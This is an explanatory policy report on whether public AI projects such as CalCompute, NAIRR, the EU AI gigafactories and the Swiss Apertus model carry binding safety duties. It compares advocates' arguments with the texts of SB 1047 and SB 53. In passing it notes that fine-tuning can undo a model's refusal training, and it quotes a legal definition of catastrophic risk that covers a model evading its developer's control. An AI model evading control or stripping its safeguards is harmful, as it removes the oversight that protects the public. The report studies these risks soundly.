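# Safety requirements in public AI projects: public computing, national models and proposals for a public option

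## What public AI projects provide and what counts as a safety mandate

Public AI means computing, data, models or services for artificial intelligence that a government funds or controls and offers for public purposes. A handful of companies own most of the computers and models in wide use, and governments give two main reasons for building their own. The first is that universities, charities and small firms often cannot pay for the computing time that AI work takes. The second is that governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers, which motivated the European Union's plan for very large AI computing centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

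The official texts behind public AI projects often promise AI that is "safe", "trustworthy" or "responsible". A safety mandate is narrower than these promises. It is a requirement in a project's law, funding terms or charter to prevent or reduce harm from AI. To tell whether a project has one, a reader needs to know what the project provides, which kind of harm the text covers, and whether anyone is required to act.

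### The layers of public provision

The lowest layer is hardware, which consists of data centres filled with accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. In July 2026, for example, the EU called for tenders for up to seven "AI gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

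"Public" computing covers quite different arrangements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on AI safety, contains a plan for a state computing cluster, CalCompute, that is to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform". In Europe, the EU and its member states acquire supercomputers through a joint undertaking, EuroHPC JU. Under its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), industrial consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and the public side will buy computing time from them. EuroHPC JU's launch notice (2026) describes public money as an "anchor customer", meaning a large early buyer whose orders make private investors willing to put up the rest. The difference matters for safety because an owner can decide what runs on its machines, while a customer has only the powers that its contract gives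 it.

Researchers can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), for an allocation, which is a grant of time on a shared computer. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the NSF is setting up an operations centre for NAIRR, which will help widen access to computing power and other resources.

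Data, the next layer up, is the text, images and records that a model learns from. A government can publish its own collections, clear the legal rights to others, or remove personal details from a collection before anyone trains on it.

The trained model comes next. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The computer gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next fragment, or token. It then measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually much shorter, on examples chosen to change its behaviour, such as medical answers or polite refusals of dangerous requests.

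Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. Engineers commonly estimate it at six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Coverage under Senate Bill 53 depends on the total computing power used to train a model, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

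When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download it, run it on their own machines, and inspect or alter it without asking permission. Apertus, a Swiss public model, also comes with its training data, code and methods, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*. The initiative is a collaboration between two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Once a model is openly released, its developer cannot recall it if a serious fault turns up later.

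The top layer is a service, such as a chatbot, that people can use without handling a model themselves. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some of California's public colleges are setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, while continuing to work with commercial providers. This comes close to a public option, which is a publicly provided service that people can choose to use alongside or instead of private ones. California also negotiated a half-price contract in 2026 for state agencies to use Anthropic's assistant Claude, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). That contract differs from a public option because the state is buying a private service for public employees.

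### Why a duty at one layer may not reach the next

Different people usually run different layers. A university group may train a model on a public computer, post the weights online, and never learn that a company in another country has built a chatbot on them. A duty placed on the computing centre does not bind the company unless another rule or contract extends that duty to it.

Start-ups, established firms, universities and public authorities will be able to use the EU's AI gigafactories to train, run and fine-tune frontier models, according to era.gv.at's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). If the only safety rule required the operator to protect the site against intruders, the operator could comply in full while a customer trained a model that was very good at breaking into hospital networks. To bind customers as well, a funder would have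 to insist on a clause in every access contract, such as a duty to test the model before release, and give somebody the power to cut off a customer who ignored it. That power would weaken once the customer had copied the finished weights to another computer, because losing access to the first one would then matter much less.

Only some of the duties placed on a model's builders protect people who use copies run by others. If the builders remove personal data before training, every copy of the weights benefits, including copies that other organisations offer as a service, as a Swiss company does with Apertus (press release, *PHOENIQS macht Apertus 1.5 verfügbar*, 2026). But a duty on the builders to monitor for misuse does not extend to those copies. The company would have to monitor its own customers, and a private copy run at home may have no monitoring at all. Safeguards built into the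 model can also be removed, because a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A filter on a public chatbot is weaker still, because it protects only that chatbot's users and anyone who downloads the weights can avoid it.

So a project that works at only one layer can promise "safe AI" fairly honestly and still have very little influence over whether the AI people eventually use is safe.

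### Severe risk, everyday safety and security

The word "safe" itself covers at least three separate aims.

Severe-risk safety is the prevention of large-scale harm. Senate Bill 53 has one of the more exact legal definitions of such harm, which it calls "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as a public encyclopaedia entry on anthrax.

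Everyday model safety covers output in ordinary use that is toxic, biased or misleading, or that reveals private information. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary of what makes Apertus "responsible" falls mostly in this category. It lists respect for opt-outs (requests by website owners to keep their pages out of AI training), the removal of personal information, and the prevention of memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages of its training text word for word. These protections are worthwhile, but they don't directly address whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

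Facility security means keeping intruders, thieves and saboteurs out of the buildings, networks and stored weights. It overlaps with severe-risk safety because someone who steals a dangerous model's weights can run the model without the developer's controls. Theft matters much less if a project plans to publish its weights, but tampering before release would still be a serious problem.

Success at one aim is poor evidence of success at another, partly because each needs a different kind of test. Evaluators can measure toxic language by running thousands of prompts and scoring the replies. They need biologists and controlled experiments to test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and people who try to break in to test a data centre's security. A model could get an excellent score for avoiding toxic language even if nobody had tested whether it helps with pathogens.

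Official language tends to combine the three. CalCompute's framework is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The gigafactories are to support technologies that meet EU standards "on data protection, safety, security, and ethics", as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. A drafter may have good reasons to use a broad phrase, since it leaves room for risks that nobody has thought of yet. But it also lets a project cite a privacy filter or a locked server room as proof that it has met the whole requirement.

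### Four questions for any safety clause

Four questions sort the requirements from the aspirations. Who is bound? What must they do? Who checks? What follows if they fail? Two invented clauses, for an imaginary National Computing Service that trains models and also lends out its machines, show the difference. The first reads:

> The Service shall advance artificial intelligence that is safe, trustworthy and beneficial to the public.

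This is a purpose clause, a statement of what a project is for. It names the Service, but it requires no particular act, and so there is nothing definite for an inspector to check or a court to enforce. The Service could satisfy it by hosting a conference. Now compare:

> Before releasing any model's weights, the Service shall arrange for an independent laboratory to test whether the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and shall send the results to the Minister at least 30 days before release. The Minister shall forbid the release if the results are missing or show that the model gives such help.

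Here the Service must complete a test and a report by a set date, the laboratory and the Minister do the checking, and failure stops the release. This is a binding duty because it specifies who must do what and attaches a check or a consequence. It is also narrow, since it does not cover cyberattacks, everyday safety, or a university that trains its own model on the Service's machines. To cover such universities, the drafter would have to put the same test into every allocation agreement.

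Senate Bill 53 contains both kinds of clause. Its phrase about "safe" AI and CalCompute, the public computing cluster it provides for, states a purpose. The act also requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Office must review the report. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can pursue. The penalties apply to developers of frontier models, so they do not cover CalCompute merely for lending computing power.

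Purpose clauses can still have practical effects. Senate Bill 53 is to be construed liberally "to effectuate its purposes", so its general wording can influence how an unclear provision is read. Such clauses can also give a cautious official some basis for adding safety conditions later. A binding duty, meanwhile, may be nearly worthless if the act it requires is trivial. For example, a duty to publish a safety policy, with a heavy fine for missing the deadline, barely specifies how good the policy has to be.

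The question about consequences needs extra care when a public body is at fault, because a fine on a state university, for example, mostly moves money from one public account to another, and the people who made the mistake may hardly notice. Losing computing time, having a release blocked or having to return a grant will probably have more effect. All four questions apply only once a clause is in force. CalCompute's part of Senate Bill 53, for example, takes effect only when the state appropriates money for it.

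### The main projects in late 2026

The four projects below operate at different layers and have reached very different stages. CalCompute is the name of both the planned state cluster and a non-profit that campaigns for it. The non-profit states that it is not a government agency. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) is the source for which two universities will run the new NAIRR centre, and *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) is the source for the figures on the use of Apertus.

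| Project | Layer | Funder | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute (California) | Computing | State of California, if it appropriates money; the 2026 budget left the project out | No cluster yet; an independently organised consortium expects to report by 1 January 2027 (StateScoop) |
| NAIRR (United States) | Computing and other research resources | US government, through the NSF | Operations centre announced in September 2026, under UC San Diego and UT Austin (Jamison) |
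| AI gigafactories (EU) | Computing | Up to €10 billion from the EU and member states, at least €20 billion from private investors (Agence Europe); firm EU commitment about €1 billion (Open Future) | Tender open, last listed deadline 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU); operation planned by mid-2028 (Euronews) |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Model and training data | Swiss public institutions (EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS), with the telecoms company Swisscom as strategic partner | In use; version 1.5 available, more than four million downloads, still weak on some key tasks (Ibrahim) |

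## How advocates argue that public provision would make AI safer

Supporters of public AI projects often expect public ownership itself to make AI safer, whatever a project's legal text requires. Academics, campaigners and foundations have made this argument in a few papers and essays since 2023.

Most of these writers begin with concerns about who controls AI. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, warned that when billionaires and corporations steer AI, it tends to reflect their interests, and he proposed a public option as a counterbalance. Advocates generally present safety as one benefit among several. They argue that a public developer would be under less commercial pressure to cut corners, that voters could hold it to account, that researchers outside the companies could study its models, and that its example would push private firms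 to do better.

A safe public model would not by itself make AI much safer overall. Many people would keep using commercial models, and someone planning a cyberattack could choose whichever model helped most. So for each route, it matters whether the benefit extends to private models.

### Less commercial pressure

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, give the fullest version of this argument. Ganesh Sitaraman is a law professor and Alex Pascal a former White House official. By "public AI" they mean publicly owned and operated computing, data and models, together with regulation of private AI firms on the pattern of public utilities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

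1. AI safety is a public good. A company that pays for safety research bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people.
2. Companies answer to shareholders, so they spend too little on safety and have reasons to release models without enough testing.
3. A public developer has no shareholders to repay.
4. A public developer would therefore do more safety work and release its models more cautiously.

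As evidence about companies, they cite a 2024 news report on how little AI research dealt with safety, and the worried employees who had left AI firms to found new ones. The Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and campaigners, makes a similar prediction in its white paper *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. It expects fact-checking and safety to be among the first things firms cut when money is short, and notes that some had already laid off their AI ethics teams. It also points to Britain's privatised water companies, which in its account took profits out of funds meant for repairs while waste flowed into the rivers. The comparison supports the claim that seeking profit can lead companies to neglect maintenance, but it is weaker evidence that a public owner would have spent more, since governments also put off repairs when budgets are tight.

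The argument is weakest where it assumes that a laboratory without shareholders will be more cautious. A public laboratory still has to get its budget renewed, may answer to a minister who wants a launch before the election, and faces pressure to beat rival countries. Sitaraman and Pascal reflect that last pressure in their own paper, where they want the United States to stay ahead of China and describe building public AI as a "sprint". Commercial pressure can also return through funding. The Public AI Network suggests that full public AI services could compete on the open market and earn revenue, but a service that depends on fees has some of the same reasons as a company to release early and to avoid annoying customers with refusals.

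Critics can also object that a public builder is one more competitor. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argue that a "relentless race" between companies leads them to invest with little regard for safety. If so, a well-funded new entrant might make the race worse, as firms hurry to stay ahead of the state and the state bids for the same engineers. The danger is greatest when the state plans to build a very capable model, and *Public AI* calls for at least one fully open-source model with capabilities close to those of the best proprietary systems.

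Advocates usually reply that public AI would do different work from private AI. Sitaraman and Pascal expect it to exist alongside private investment and address problems that firms neglect, including safety. Sieker and colleagues recommend building a lasting capacity for open development rather than simply competing with commercial laboratories. In a later policy brief, *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) argue that Europe should judge AI by whether it meets documented public needs and should not copy the American or Chinese approach.

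This answers the objection for a public medical model or a laboratory that mainly studies other people's models, but not really for a general-purpose model meant to stay near the frontier, because the leading companies would then set the pace for the public developer too. Even a public laboratory under no pressure would leave the pressure on private firms unchanged.

### Democratic accountability

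A public developer answers to people who have no power over a company's board. Sitaraman and Pascal list oversight by Congress, scrutiny by the press, and political appointees who manage risks to the president. *An Alternative to Regulation*, a short paper by four machine-learning and governance researchers (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), goes further. It claims that public AI has an "enforceable form of democratic input built in". This input might come through public hearings, a simple vote, or learning from citizens' use of the system. The paper contrasts this with schemes that invite the public to comment on models that remain in private hands.

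This would make AI safer only if the public could change how developers build a model and used that power to ask for safety. Advocates say much more about the power than about what voters would do with it. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier imagines political oversight directing a public programme to address privacy, low pay for technology workers, carbon emissions and the use of unlicensed data. The Berkman Klein Center's *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024) quotes him and his co-authors Nathan Sanders and Norman Eisen on models that would follow democratic principles and protect minority rights. These aims are serious, and privacy at least is part of everyday model safety, but none of them addresses severe risk. The Public AI Network comes closer when it suggests that public systems might refuse tasks with a high risk of use in disinformation campaigns, though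 it offers this only as an example.

Sitaraman and Pascal apply the argument to severe risk. If an AI system with dangerous and unexpected abilities appears, they would prefer that public employees encounter it first. They argue that the government would probably handle such a system in a closed, classified facility, which could help contain it, while companies would lean towards releasing it. The government also has decades of practice in guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

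A classified facility may be a good place to contain a dangerous system, but secrecy makes it hard for voters and journalists to see what the government does with it. The paper does not address this conflict. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that the state can innovate, but very few members of Congress knew what that project was for. To get both containment and accountability, a law would have to give an independent inspector the clearance to enter the facility and the authority to stop the work.

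**Misuse by the government.** The advocates concede that public control can go wrong. Sitaraman and Pascal call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight, citing the surveillance of civil rights leaders and the bulk collection of personal data. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) accept that corruption can reach public bodies too, but answer that elections at least give the public some control over them. That is a fair point against companies, but elections offer less protection to an unpopular minority, since a majority may be content with how the government treats it. According to Sieker and colleagues, the 2024 paper on public AI by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, calls for many public, civic and commercial builders, so that neither large technology companies nor national governments can decide AI's future alone.

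A government that both builds AI and regulates it also has a conflict of interest. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe a similar conflict in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, which discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the United States take half of the stock in leading AI companies. They argue that a government which profits from those companies would be tempted to clear away regulations for them. Their example is Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies in which the state's investment fund holds shares has held back climate policy. A public model has no share price, but a minister who has staked a career on one might be reluctant to publish a bad test result. Much the same reasoning suggests that whoever checks the model should not report to whoever built it.

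Sitaraman and Pascal argue that governments' lack of technical skill is a reason to start developing public AI. In their account, decades of contracting out have drained governments of expertise and produced failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website. They add that in-house staff would be better at judging what private suppliers offer. The Ash Center, a Harvard institute for the study of democratic governance, likewise recommends recruiting technical staff and training existing civil servants so that agencies outsource less. Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, criticises Sitaraman and Pascal's paper in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complaining that papers written from the government's point of view are often full of misunderstandings or ideas six months out of date.

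Vincent and colleagues use the same idea to argue separately that building AI gives governments practical experience that helps them regulate it. This benefit could extend to private models, and the paper notes that it may remain even if few people use the public one. But it depends on the builders sharing what they learn with regulators, for example through secondments or formal advice. Governments can also get some of the benefit more cheaply by testing models that others have built. The Public AI Network itself lists the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, as a public auditing service.

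Democratic input may not require public ownership. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a law under which developers would have to train every model above a certain size or capability on a publicly written "constitution" and the case law that develops around it. Regular audits would check compliance, and firms that complied would gain some legal protection. Such a law would apply directly to private models, and a statute can be as enforceable as a vote inside a public agency. Public ownership adds control over the many daily choices that lawmakers do not foresee.

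### Research by people outside the companies

An outside researcher who wants to study a commercial chatbot can usually send it prompts and record the answers. Vincent and colleagues explain that this can mislead because the company may be running several models together, or filtering prompts before they reach the model, without revealing either. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the researcher cannot tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a filter caught the request, and so cannot tell what would happen if the filter failed.

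A public developer could open up the internals of its models and share evidence of how the models behave in real use, which releasing code and weights alone does not provide. Vincent and colleagues compare this role to that of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose machines serve researchers from many institutions. Sieker and colleagues add that if a model is fully open, including its training data, outsiders can reproduce the results and audit the system independently. Sitaraman and Pascal want public employees and independent non-profit researchers to be able to use government machines to build frontier models and test their safety.

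If this worked, the benefit would extend beyond public models. Anyone could use a method for finding hidden faults in a public model, and it may well work on a private one.

Access that helps researchers can also help people who want to misuse AI. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that capable models could assist with persuasive misinformation, dangerous substances and the discovery of security flaws. Developers can respond by monitoring how people use a system or by governing how it is created, and Vincent and colleagues say public AI emphasises the second approach. A developer might, for instance, leave certain material out of the training data. But many abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software for the hospital to fix can also find them for an attacker.

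They also accept that full transparency is sometimes undesirable, and suggest degrees of transparency, with public auditing for models too risky to open completely. One could imagine vetted researchers examining the weights on a public machine while everyone else uses a monitored service. That would be hard to reconcile with the fully open release that Sieker and colleagues recommend. Sitaraman and Pascal expressly set aside the dispute over open and closed models. The advocates therefore all value outside research but do not agree on how much access outsiders should have.

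How much researchers could learn from a public model also depends on how capable it is. Sanders and Schneier write that Apertus, the Swiss public model, does not seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance. Researchers can learn plenty from a weaker model, such as how training data shapes its answers or when it repeats private text, but much less about how to contain abilities it lacks. For work on severe risk, they would probably need a public model near the frontier, which again raises the concern about adding a competitor.

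### A public benchmark for private firms

The idea of a "public option" comes largely from American debates about health insurance. A government plan would compete with private plans, and insurers would have to match it or lose customers. Sanders and Schneier want public AI to work in the same way, as a "competitive baseline" that private products must meet or exceed to win business. Schneier had earlier written of an implicit standard for private services. This is the route with the most direct claim to make private AI safer, and it asks a lot of the market:

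- Users must be able to see which service is safer.
- Enough of them must care about the difference to switch.
- The public service must be good enough in other respects to be a real alternative.
- Firms must respond by improving safety, and not by cutting prices or adding features.

Vincent and colleagues write that the quality of public AI has to be at least competitive with private options "or risk irrelevance". Sanders and Schneier think Apertus can set an example despite its weaker performance, because it does far better than commercial models on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules. They say this suggests how public institutions might press companies to behave responsibly. They do not name a company that has changed its behaviour in response, and they give no data from healthcare to support the comparison.

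Chile has provided a good test of the analogy outside AI. From 2015, many of its municipalities opened public pharmacies that competed with private ones. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects using the pharmacies' gradual spread across the country and a field experiment with consumers. The public pharmacies sold the same drugs at about a third of the private price, though their service was worse. Private pharmacies raised their prices, because the customers who cared most about price had moved to the public pharmacies and those who stayed were less likely to leave over a small increase. This left the customers who stayed worse off, but those who switched benefited and the policy helped consumers overall. The paper estimates that public pharmacies nationwide would reduce consumers' yearly spending on drugs by 1.6 per cent.

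The study measured prices, not safety, so it can't show what would happen with AI. It does show that a cheap, lower-quality public service can draw away some customers without pushing private firms to lower their prices. Universities and public agencies that value transparency might similarly move to a public AI model and benefit from it, but their departure would leave private firms with customers who care more about raw capability, giving those firms less reason to be open.

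Severe risks pose a deeper problem for market competition, because the harm falls largely on people who never chose the product. A hospital hit by a cyberattack probably had no say in which AI model the attacker used, and the attacker is unlikely to switch to one with better safeguards. Competition can reward privacy or accuracy, which customers want for themselves, but it has no obvious way to reward a firm for refusing to help with a weapon.

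A public benchmark could work through governments instead. The Public AI Network hopes that public builders will develop high standards for safe design that others adopt or the law makes compulsory. If a public laboratory has already run a demanding test at reasonable cost, a company will find it harder to tell legislators that the test is impractical. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that even a public system that only government agencies could use would strengthen the state's position when buying from private companies, since the state could do the work itself if their offers were poor. They mainly have prices and delivery dates in mind, but the state could insist on safety tests in the same way. Neither mechanism depends on consumers noticing safety, which makes this argument more convincing for severe risks than the one about winning customers.

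### What the advocates ask for

Safety takes up a modest share of most of these texts. It is most prominent in Sitaraman and Pascal's paper, where it is the subject of two of the four main arguments and fills about three of the 24 pages.

| Text | Main concerns | Place of safety | Safety measures for public AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues | Learning by building, participation, research | A short discussion of misuse, and remarks on transparency | A mechanism to limit misuse, with its form left open |
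| Sitaraman and Pascal | National security, competition, independence from suppliers | Two of four main arguments | Strict privacy rules and independent oversight |
| Public AI Network | Access, accountability, lasting public goods | Norms for safe design; fear that firms will cut safety | Binding oversight, with several possible forms |
| Sieker and colleagues | Concentration of power, open models | Criticism of the corporate race | None among the three core recommendations (open models, public computing, talent) |
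| Tarkowski and Sieker | European sovereignty and access | AI as a "normal technology", with existential risk set aside | Public control, through oversight, funding or direct provision |
| Sanders and Schneier | Concentration of wealth and power | A passing comparison with car and drug makers | None |

Mozilla's paper follows the same pattern. According to Tech Brew (2024), its policy requests are funding for open infrastructure and research, antitrust action, financial incentives for public AI, and protection for workers. Its examples of neglected projects include detecting illegal mines and matching cancer patients to clinical trials, according to Future of Good's *‘Activist’ tech company Mozilla to push for public AI infrastructure*. Mozilla does ask for safety in the Mozilla Foundation's petition *Add Your Name*, but the petition puts it under "enforceable regulations" and lists public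 tools as a separate demand.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) makes that division of labour nearly explicit. It responds to people who prefer regulation to public investment by arguing that regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access or equal participation. That is a good reason to build public AI, but it concerns access and leaves much of the work of preventing harm to regulators.

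A binding duty would specify who must act, who checks and what follows from failure, and none of the measures in the table yet does all three. Vincent and colleagues say that public AI "must have a mechanism" against misuse, but not who should run it or whether a failed test would stop a release. Sitaraman and Pascal propose an independent overseer, but its task is to protect Americans' rights, and they do not give it the power to block a dangerous model. A legislator working from these general arguments for public AI would have to write a safety clause almost from scratch. Proposals for a public frontier laboratory tend to be more specific, and some would write safety into the charter.

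## CalCompute: what a founding law requires

California's legislators have twice put a plan for a public computing cluster into a bill about severe AI risk. If any founding law imposed a real safety duty on a public project, it would probably be one of these, because the drafters had already defined large-scale harm and set penalties for companies.

The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. It would have required developers of the models it covered to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. That number of operations is about 24 times the number in the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights. The bill also proposed CalCompute and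 placed duties on operators of the clusters used for such training.

### Checks on customers in SB 1047

Banks have to find out who their customers are and what they want an account for, and SB 1047 would have brought a similar rule to computing. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model (the bill's term for a model above the threshold), the operator would have had to follow written procedures to:

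- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model
- repeat both steps before each use if the customer kept coming back for that much computing
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
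- be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was using to train or run models.

An operator could have done all of this and still hosted a dangerous training run. The bill required it to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model, but not to refuse one who did, and did not say when to use the shutdown. The main benefits would have been better records for investigators and less chance of anyone training a very large model anonymously. The penalties were small for the businesses involved. They could be up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one. The first-violation maximum was 0.05 per cent of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered.

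These duties would probably not have applied to CalCompute if the University of California had run it. They applied to a "person that operates a computing cluster", and the definition of a person lists individuals, companies and associations, followed by "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that the listed entities are nongovernmental too. The argument that the duties would still apply because the university's governing board, the Regents, is legally a corporation, and corporations are on the list, seems weak given those closing words. A private contractor running the machines for the state would have found it much harder to claim an exemption.

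A public cluster might also have been too small for the bill to cover, since the bill counted only clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an independent group that campaigns for the California cluster, says the pilot of NAIRR, the national research resource, had a capacity of about 3.77 × 10¹⁸, equivalent to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On those figures, the threshold was more than 26 times the pilot's capacity, or about 130,000 chips.

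A start-up that trained a covered model on CalCompute would still have had a developer's duties under the bill. Free computing time would not have kept the model below the $100 million threshold, because the bill valued computing at average market prices.

### How the cluster survived the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to the coalition's summary, he said the bill covered models based on computational size alone, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Other opponents, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought it was too broad and feared it would hold back open-source AI. These objections concerned the rules for companies and had little bearing on the case for a public cluster. Researchers from Stanford's Human-Centered AI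 Institute, which Li co-founded, have since joined a group preparing plans for CalCompute.

Wiener tried again in 2025, starting with less contentious provisions. The February version of his new bill, SB 53, covered CalCompute and whistleblower protections. In July he added transparency rules for large developers, drawing on advice from a working group Newsom had convened after the veto. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

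The customer checks did not return. SB 53 places no duties on the operators of computing clusters, whether public or private.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What CalCompute is to advance | AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" | The same four adjectives |
| Framework due | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What brings the plan into force | Money in a budget act | Money in a budget act "or other measure" |
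| Duties on cluster operators | Customer checks, records, ability to shut down | None |

Supporters had principled reasons for keeping the cluster and the company rules together. Under the findings at the start of SB 1047, the state should avoid "the most severe risks" and make computing accessible to academics and start-ups as well as large companies. When SB 53 became law, Wiener similarly described a responsibility to support innovation while putting "commonsense guardrails" in place. A floor analysis for the California Legislature lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project has called computing power "the highway system of the AI revolution", an argument about who gets to use it.

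Pairing the cluster with the company rules probably had a political purpose as well. Opponents had warned that SB 1047 would hurt researchers and small developers, and a public cluster offered those same people something useful. But the pairing also meant that the 2024 veto, which was aimed at the company rules, blocked the cluster too.

It has also made CalCompute look more like a safety measure than it is. The enacted CalCompute section doesn't mention safety testing, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 analysis described the cluster as a way to "support AI research and safety testing".

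### What the CalCompute section requires

The law California enacted provides for a consortium of 14 unpaid members within the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's purchasing, staffing and technology. The agency's Secretary appoints eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations. The Senate Rules Committee appoints the other three from interested groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

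The text reserves no seat for a specialist in AI safety or security, though the Secretary could choose one as a technology expert. SB 1047 did reserve such seats on a separate body, the Board of Frontier Models, which was to approve regulations for large models. Its nine members would have included experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The drafters evidently thought such experts were needed to regulate companies but not to design a public cluster.

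The consortium must write a framework for creating CalCompute that advances AI with the four qualities in the table. To do this, the framework must, "at a minimum", both foster research and innovation that benefits the public and widen access to computing. Neither of these is a safety measure. The consortium could meet both specific requirements by designing an affordable, well-run cluster for cancer researchers and start-ups, with no check on what they trained.

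The section can be read more strictly, since the word "safe" ought to add some requirement and "at a minimum" allows further measures. The consortium could therefore propose safety conditions. But the section gives no test for whether a framework is safe enough and gives nobody the power to reject one that isn't.

The framework goes to the Legislature in a report with seven required elements:

- a survey of the state's existing cloud computing
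- the cost of CalCompute and possible sources of money
- its governance and operation
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce
- any planned partnerships or contracts with outside bodies
- ways to make use of current public employees.

The list of required elements does not include safety. Safety requirements would fit most naturally in the rules for use, because whoever selects projects could ask applicants what they plan to train and make computing time conditional on tests. The governance element could name someone to read the test results.

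The law requires the consortium to write the framework and the agency to send it to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. It gives no safety duty to the cluster's operator or future users. Legislators' oversight consists of receiving the report, and they need not adopt its recommendations. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in a public register of required reports, has a space for the filing date, so anyone can see whether the report has arrived. The law sets no penalty if the report is late or thin. The consortium dissolves once the report is submitted, so it would not be there to check whether the finished cluster followed its advice.

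Even these duties do not take effect until the section is funded, so the consortium does not yet legally exist and the January deadline binds nobody. Secondary accounts can give a different impression. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) that the measure "establishes" a public cluster. In the signing announcement, the Governor of California (2025) called the consortium itself CalCompute and said that it "will advance" safe AI.

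### The position in late 2026

According to the UC CalCompute Coalition's website, the state left CalCompute out of its budget in a May 2026 review, so the official appointments could not go ahead. An independent group that had been working with the agency then formed its own consortium. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and outside organisations.

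It shares a website with the coalition and with the non-profit CalCompute, whose appeal for donations gives the fullest account of the work. The appeal is for $3,700 for AI writing and research tools and $10,000 for rented computing, which is very little for a study meant to design a state computing system and estimate its cost. Working groups meet daily and the whole group weekly. The group planned to have its recommendations on governance and use ready by October 2026 and those on the workforce and partnerships by December.

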